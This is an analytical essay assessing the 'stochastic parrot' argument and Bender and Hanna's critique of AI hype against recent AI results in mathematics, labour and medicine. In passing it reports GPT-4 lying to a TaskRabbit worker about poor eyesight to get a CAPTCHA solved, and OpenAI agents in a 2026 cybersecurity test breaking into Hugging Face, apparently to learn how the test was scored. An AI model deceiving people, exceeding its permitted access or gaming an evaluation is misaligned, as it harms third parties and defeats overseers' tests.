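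People can't easily switch this habit off, so they apply it to synthetic text too. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 continued a series of questions and answers about the Russian mercenary group Wagner with a long biography of its leader, including his year of birth, a seat in parliament and the battalions he had commanded in several wars. A reader would assume that somebody had looked this up. According to Bender and colleagues, the writer the reader imagines doesn't exist, so coherence is "in the eye of the beholder" and the sense of having understood someone is an illusion.

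The harm comes when the text is biased or false. A model might describe a woman's account of sexism as a "tantrum" because its training data contains such descriptions. This may hurt women who read it and confirm other readers' prejudices. If somebody posts the text online, it can end up in the next model's training data. For false text, the paper cites a 2017 case in which Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them," and Israeli police arrested him. Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with invented sympathizers, so that recruits feel surrounded by people who agree with them. Bender and her colleagues add that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for its truth.

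In 2021 most of these harms were predictions. The arrest had happened, but it involved a man who meant something that the translation lost. The account of readers convincingly explains why fluent text is poor evidence of understanding. It doesn't show that understanding is absent, because readers also assume that somebody meant something when they read letters from real people, and they are usually right. The paper relies on Bender and Koller's argument about form to show that nobody meant anything by a language model's text.

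### The passage, phrase by phrase

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes at the end of the paper's account of readers. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first states that there is no communicative intent behind a language model's text, and that the text rests neither on "any model of the world" nor on a model of what the reader is thinking. It then defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities but without reference to meaning.

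For a system that only predicts text, the easiest claim to defend is that it has no communicative intent. Salvaggio (2026), who went through the passage sentence by sentence, accepts this claim and adds that the output carries the intent of the company that built the system. A footnote in the Stochastic Parrots paper suggests asking whether the system or its owner is accountable for the truth of the output, to distinguish real intent from a program that merely steers a model toward a topic.

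"Stochastic Parrots" makes a sweeping factual claim when it says that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world." It reasons that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine can't do this. That may support the paper's claims about intent and the reader's mind, but it has no bearing on whether the machine has a model of the world. A weather simulator has one, though it can't share thoughts either. Jin and Rinard's robot experiment is evidence against the claim, at least in a small artificial world. Salvaggio defends a narrower reading, in which a language model represents how people talk and not the present state of things. On his view, even an assistant that looks up a train's position only receives more text. His reading is easier to defend, but the paper's claim is broader because it denies "any" model of the world.

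The claim Salvaggio finds hardest to accept is that the text isn't based on a model of the reader's mind. Companies ask people to rate a chatbot's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer, so an imagined reader shapes the text. He also points out that web text is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, but he answers that the data contain the form of that sharing without the intent behind it.

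"Haphazardly" and "stochastic" refer to chance. The program that runs a language model uses the model's probabilities to pick each next piece of text, usually with some randomness, though developers can have it always take the most probable piece. The probabilities themselves are not haphazard. If they were, the text would not hold together over several paragraphs, and the paper agrees that it appears to.

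"Stitching together" can mean two things, depending on the size of the pieces. If the pieces are words or parts of words, every language model does this, and so does everyone who writes English. If they are longer stretches of text, the phrase means that the output is a patchwork of copied fragments. That would justify the comparison with a parrot, but researchers can check this claim, and it is false for much of what current systems write.

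The remark about probabilities fits pre-training well but describes later training less well. Kempt and Lavie (2026) explain in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that developers now also reward models for answers that people prefer and for answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. After such training, a model's probabilities depend partly on which answers were rewarded, and not only on which words tend to follow which in the training text. The phrase "without any reference to meaning" repeats the conclusion of the 2020 argument, so it is only as well supported as that argument.

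Two of the paper's authors returned to the phrase in 2026. In March, Mitchell wrote in *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot* that it refers to language models, not to "AI." In May, Bender wrote in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* that it is a description, neither an argument nor an insult. The two statements are consistent, since the 2021 paper explicitly applies the phrase to systems trained to predict strings. But at least one claim in the description, about models of the world, looks wrong as written. People also understandably hear an insult, because "to parrot" means to repeat without understanding.

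OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applied the phrase to people when he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Tyson, in *LLM?*, reports Bender's view that Altman totally missed the point. The Stochastic Parrots paper argues that people speak because they have something to communicate, and that language models have nothing to communicate. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, still defend the phrase when writers use it with "mechanistic precision." They think critics shouldn't soften it just because models have improved, since what matters is what kind of work the models do and who bears the burden. But being precise about the mechanism also requires accounting for how it has changed since 2021.

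### Two open problems in mathematics

An open problem in mathematics is a good test of the patchwork reading because there is no published solution to copy. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of a given number of points in a plane has substantially more pairs exactly one unit apart than a suitably scaled grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that better arrangements exist. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

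The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in simple terms. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, the expected number of primes up to n would differ from the true count by not much more than the square root of n. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked 1,484,729 declarations with an independently written program and found no errors.

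Aaronson's title is a joke mocking the 2021 phrase. Several readers missed the joke, which has a serious objection behind it. In Bender's account, readers make synthetic text seem coherent by imagining a writer and filling in what that writer must have meant. A proof checker does neither. It has no shared background to draw on and rejects the proof if a single step fails. The coherence of those 17 million lines therefore can't come from a reader's interpretation.

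Bender responds to examples of impressive output by saying that it is a remix of the training data and that the products contain components besides a language model. Her point about components is fair. A system that writes Lean proofs can run its attempts through the proof checker to identify the ones that fail, which a pure text predictor can't do. The proofs therefore don't show what the systems defined in the 2021 paper could do alone. But if "stochastic parrot" applies only to one component, people learn little from the phrase about the products they use.

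"Remix" is harder to assess. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces the hardest part of the argument to theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds of a kind known from Iwasawa theory, all established tools of number theory. Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares it to Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess by searching deeper than any human could. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge, who also contributed, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

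So the proof combined mostly old parts in a new way. Mathematicians also build proofs from earlier theorems, but none had found this one. Zador says that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said five weeks earlier that the problem needed something beyond current AI. If "remix" covers a proof like this, it also covers most of what mathematicians do, and we can't use it to identify what a model can't produce. If it means rearranging passages from the training data, the proof is a clear counterexample.

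Kempt and Lavie had already argued in January 2026 that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models and that people should now drop it. Newer models write out intermediate steps, test them and correct their mistakes, so they gain information from what they have just written, which a parrot does not. Kempt and Lavie also worry that people who think of these systems as parrots will underestimate them, leaving those people more exposed to the risks and less inclined to demand regulation. They agree with Bender that the models lack grounding and understanding, but unlike the 2021 paper, they hold that a system can reason without understanding, by imitating the steps of people who reason well. They also called such reasoning brittle, a claim that is hard to maintain about mathematics after the results of that autumn.

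The 2021 paper said that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form." Writing a formal proof is such a task. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that a machine can check a formal proof mechanically without anyone finding it intelligible. The Riemann proof is therefore consistent with the paper's claim, but it shows that the limit is much less restrictive than it sounded in 2021. It doesn't show that Claude understood the theorem in Bender's sense, because a Lean file can be correct whether or not its author intended to communicate anything.

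For now, people don't understand the proof very well either. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true." The Association for Human Mathematics, in *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objects that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof or to understand it. This objection is close to the 2021 paper's concern about text that nobody is responsible for. The checkers remove much of the concern about whether the theorem is true, but they can't explain the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems that still leaves thirteen steps unproved.

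Mathematicians have got further with an earlier AI result, a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked it. They had to interpret the proof, as Bender says readers always do, and they needed all their training to follow it. But none of them had a proof beforehand, so it didn't come from them.

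## How Bender and Hanna explain AI hype, and how their claims have fared

For years before AI systems proved famous theorems, companies exaggerated what their systems could do. Bender criticizes such announcements with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. Hanna is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Bender and Hanna got to know each other online in 2020 and wrote a book together before they first met in person.

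### Reading the footnotes aloud

In 2022 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google published an essay, "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", that takes about an hour to read. Bender thought every paragraph was hype, but there was too much to answer in a series of tweets. Margaret Mitchell had suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters watch bad science-fiction films and joke throughout. Bender and Hanna did this with the essay on a livestream, which they expected to last an hour. They needed several sessions, then moved on to other texts, and the streams became a podcast. By its third anniversary, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2025) had 63 episodes and 250,000 downloads.

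*A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023) is a typical episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before, along with a safety report it called a system card. Hanna estimated that about 70 of the card's roughly 100 citations were to OpenAI's own unreviewed work. The press had widely covered one story from the card, in which GPT-4 asks a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and claims to have poor eyesight when the worker asks if it is a robot. Bender pointed out that the card doesn't make clear what the testers typed, or at what point the model's output went to the worker.

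They turned next to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence," a 154-page paper on GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) Bender objected that the paper's tests lacked construct validity, meaning that nobody had shown they measure what they are meant to measure. A bar exam may measure something about a person who wants to practice law, but it might not measure the same thing in a language model. She also found that the paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement in the *Wall Street Journal*, signed by 52 people, which affirmed average differences in IQ between racial groups.

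An open letter calling for a pause in AI development came last. It cited "Sparks" as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It also cited "Stochastic Parrots" on the risks of AI with human-competitive intelligence, a subject the 2021 paper had not discussed.

Checking footnotes worked well on the letter, which cited a paper for a claim that paper didn't make, but less well on "Sparks." A definition's origin, however ugly, doesn't change how GPT-4 performed on the tasks Bubeck's team gave it, and Bender said she hadn't read the whole paper. Her objection about construct validity is much better because it applies to the tasks themselves.

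### From a word in a paper to a cut in pay

In *The AI Con* (May 2025), Bender and Hanna describe hype as inflating a product's importance until people fear missing out if they don't buy or invest in it right away. They say AI hype also draws on an old fantasy of thinking machines. In their typical story, someone oversells an automated system, people use it for what they were told it could do, and somebody gets hurt.

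Overselling can start with one word, such as "understand," which BERT's developers, Google and *Fortune* all used about the model. A reader may then rely on a program for information it can't provide. Bender and Hanna give the example of a professor at Texas A&M University who pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT in May 2023 and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT had no way to check, but its answer was yes. The professor believed it and gave the whole class incomplete grades, and some seniors temporarily went without their diplomas.

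The chain ends with someone buying the product or paying workers less. Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* (2025) highlights the book's account of the 2023 screenwriters' strike. Film studios planned to pay writers a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts, even if the changes were so extensive that the scripts were effectively new. The plan could work even if the software wrote bad scripts, because the studios only needed a reason to call the work rewriting.

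In *"The AI Con" Con*, the blogger benthams finds it curious that Bender and Hanna expect AI to replace jobs without making anyone more productive. The screenwriters' case helps answer this objection. Both can happen if employers cut staff and accept worse work, though companies seem less likely to keep doing this for years if customers can tell the difference.

Two studies from 2024 tested parts of the chain. In *AnthroScore*, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how often writers describe technology as if it were a person. Their method takes a sentence such as "The model understands the question," hides "the model," and has a language model of BERT's type estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. If P(human) is the probability of words like "he" and "she," and P(nonhuman) that of words like "it," then:

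score = log [P(human) / P(nonhuman)]

A score of 0 means the sentence suits a person and a thing equally well, and a score of 1 means a person is about 2.7 times as likely. Across 15 years of research papers, Cheng and colleagues found that wording that treats technology as human had steadily increased and was most common in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. This supports Bender's account of how such language spreads, although some of the gap may exist because headline writers have only a few words to attract readers.

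In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Nanna Inie, Bender and colleagues tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust AI products more. They described invented products to 954 people, randomly varying whether a description made the product sound human, and asked which they would trust. Overall, the human-like descriptions didn't make people any more likely to trust a product. Trust depended more on the type of product in combination with the type of human-like wording.

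This fits poorly with the chain, and Bender deserves credit for helping to publish it. The experiment is limited because reading a short description is very different from talking for weeks to a chatbot that calls itself "I." But it suggests that changing "understands" to "processes" in a product description won't do much to protect people. Inie and Bender still recommended plainer wording in a January 2026 op-ed and again in June in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter. One can defend that wording as more accurate even if it has no effect on trust.

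### One name for many programs

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term. They point out that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI, because the term is used for products whose sellers benefit if buyers think of them as human-like. They prefer to say "automation" and specify what is being automated, such as bail decisions, film recommendations, translation, or writing text. When they do write "AI," they invite readers to imagine scare quotes around it or substitute a silly name like "mathy maths."

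The term "artificial intelligence" dates from a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. According to Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, they needed a single label for a mixed set of problems that would also distance them from Norbert Wiener's neighboring field of cybernetics. She argues that the label still covers unrelated programs, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or match photographs of faces. Grouping them, she says, suggests a single thing that can learn anything, although "they are all purpose-built."

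That is true of protein predictors and face matchers, but much less so of chatbots. In 2026 the same chatbot can translate a letter, describe a photograph and write a program. Bender distinguishes three things researchers mean by generality: a system may cope with new examples of the task it was trained for, an algorithm may suit many tasks if developers retrain it for each, or a system may learn as flexibly as a person. She finds the third claim the most harmful. Chatbots now go beyond the second sense, because one trained system can handle many tasks without having to learn the way people do.

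LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) complains that the book itself lumps older technology together with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Bender and Hanna do this because they are writing about everything companies sell as AI, but it makes some of their evidence less relevant than it looks. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched his driver's license photo to footage of a thief. The arrest was a serious harm, but it isn't evidence about ChatGPT. The book also includes the algorithm that set British students' exam grades in 2020. The exam regulator designed it to keep results in line with earlier years and didn't market it as AI.

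### Enthusiasts and doomsayers

In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)," the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy presented as statistics. In their view, people who promise that AI will cure cancer and people who fear it will kill everyone both assume that it is, or soon will be, immensely powerful. They argue that both groups make AI's developers look important and draw attention away from people like Williams.

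The "Sparks" paper illustrates the shared premise. The letter calling for a pause cited it as grounds for alarm. Agüera y Arcas and the AI researcher Peter Norvig linked to it in an essay to support their claim that the most important parts of AGI had already arrived. A later episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 criticized that essay.

But a premise can be true even if both groups have reasons to exaggerate it. On the 2023 episode, Bender mocked the tests of whether GPT-4 might "go rogue" as the most ridiculous part of the system card. She called them "criti-hype," the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats the hype. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.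 The attack was far less serious than human extinction, but testing for such behavior no longer looks ridiculous.

### Bubeck's answer

In March 2025, Bender debated Bubeck, who had since moved to OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that "language models understand" is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. She said developers would also have to disclose their training data, because otherwise a good answer might show only how closely a model fits that data.

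Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding. He thought people could judge it only by questioning a system at length, and said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder." The 2021 paper had used almost the same phrase about coherence, to argue that readers are under an illusion. Bubeck meant that users should ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand more. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot understands anything. He ended by calling language models both parrot and spark, which is much more cautious than his paper's title.

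That October, Bubeck was involved in a clearer case of hype. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to a fairly modest post in which he said GPT-5 had "solved" one of Paul Erdős's problems by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then announced results on a total of ten problems "listed as open," and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted the news. Many people thought this meant GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation." As TechCrunch (2025) reported, "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

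Fortune (2025) reported that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff apologized. Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions, but said he knew how hard it is to search the literature. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus holds Bubeck partly responsible because Bubeck had also posted that the model had "found a solution." Bloom knew the problems well enough to refute the claim quickly, but most claims about office software are never checked by someone with comparable expertise.

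AI tools later helped mathematicians mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature in the same way. In May 2026, an OpenAI model actually disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, which showed that such announcements are not always empty, despite the October fiasco.

Samuel Bowman had warned against this kind of mistake in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He argued that researchers reacting to hype often play down what language technology can do, for instance by citing the failures of older models as if current ones shared them. He thought this would make critics less credible when they warn about real harms and leave society less prepared for more capable systems. His warning applies to parts of *The AI Con*, such as its account of the failure of Galactica, a science model that Meta withdrew after three days in 2022. The episode shows that Meta oversold Galactica,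 but it is weak evidence about later models.

### What to ask, and when to refuse

Bender and Hanna want people to ask how a company tested its product, and what data and labor went into it. Scroll.in also quotes their book's advice to ask who benefits, who is harmed and what those people can do about it. Bender and Hanna avoid words that make software sound human. According to Inside Story, they reject "hallucination" for false output because it makes light of mental illness and implies that the program perceives something. In 2023 Bender said that OpenAI should be legally accountable for whatever its models produce.

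At the debate with Bubeck, Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in education, health care and the legal system, where she considers it worse than nothing. She has since taken a harder line. In April 2026 she co-wrote a newsletter telling patients not to let doctors record them. In July, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Who's Responsible for "Responsible AI"?* (2026) attacked the idea of "responsible use" in schools. In August, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter on leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI.

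Asking how well a product did in tests makes little sense if no answer could change your mind. Bender can reply that some harms don't depend on performance. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has missed the practice of writing one, however good the essay is. This argument is strong for homework but much weaker for something like a summary of a legal contract, where the client mainly needs it to be right.

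New Scientist's *This new book is a one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble* (2025) calls *The AI Con* "a frustrating read." The *Reviews* page on the book's website quotes a kinder passage from the same magazine, which says many of the book's arguments about social harm are correct even if AI is more powerful than Bender and Hanna suggest. A reviewer at LLRX objects that Bender and Hanna won't admit generative AI has benefits. The reviewer once taught in a crowded school in a very poor part of West Virginia and believes generative AI would have helped the students there.

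On her and Hanna's anniversary episode, Bender said that people ask them about the good uses of AI more than anything else, and called the question tedious. But in their book, she and Hanna accept spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need attention, and GeekWire reported in 2023 that Bender separates special-purpose tools like machine translation from generative AI. So the disagreement is mostly about chatbots and image generators. LLRX offers personal experience with these products, while Bender and Hanna offer mostly cases of harm, and neither can show how often the products help or hurt.

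### Paid work, medicine and productivity

On the book's jacket, the answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs is "LOL." Bender and Hanna write that sellers use the name "AI" to suggest machines can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity." The Remote Labor Index comes close to testing whether machines can do such things. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, including design and animation, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

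Agents still fail at most of the projects, and a job involves more than finishing separate projects. But if a task intrinsically required human creativity, a better model shouldn't have been able to do it a year later. Bender could say that evaluators see only the finished work and not how the agent made it, but the same is true of a client paying for an animation.

Bender and Hanna's doubts about self-driving cars haven't held up well either. They joke that such cars are always just around the corner, but Waymo was already selling driverless rides in several American cities when the book came out. Their point that robotaxis usually need help from remote staff is a fair one about hidden labor, but it doesn't show that the cars are still a future technology.

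A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared breast cancer screening with and without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for the usual two radiologists, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. The result is evidence against dismissing all medical AI, but it doesn't contradict Bender and Hanna, who had named this use as sensible, and the researchers tested the software in the way they recommend in their book.

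The evidence on productivity fits their claims better. On her *Media* page, Bender lists an article she and Hanna wrote for *WIRED* in December 2025, with a Japanese headline to the effect that productivity gains from AI will turn out to be an illusion. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large." He estimated that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3 percent, but that increase comes from spending on AI and doesn't show that AI makes anyone work faster.

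Furman's assessment fits the *WIRED* prediction so far, but it can't show whether the gains are missing or just late, since companies may take years to reorganize around a new tool. The book's forecast of a crash is even harder to check. Hughey, who recommends the book highly, quotes its statement that the bubble will burst, "with luck sooner rather than later." Bender and Hanna gave no date, so the continuing boom in late 2026 doesn't prove them wrong.
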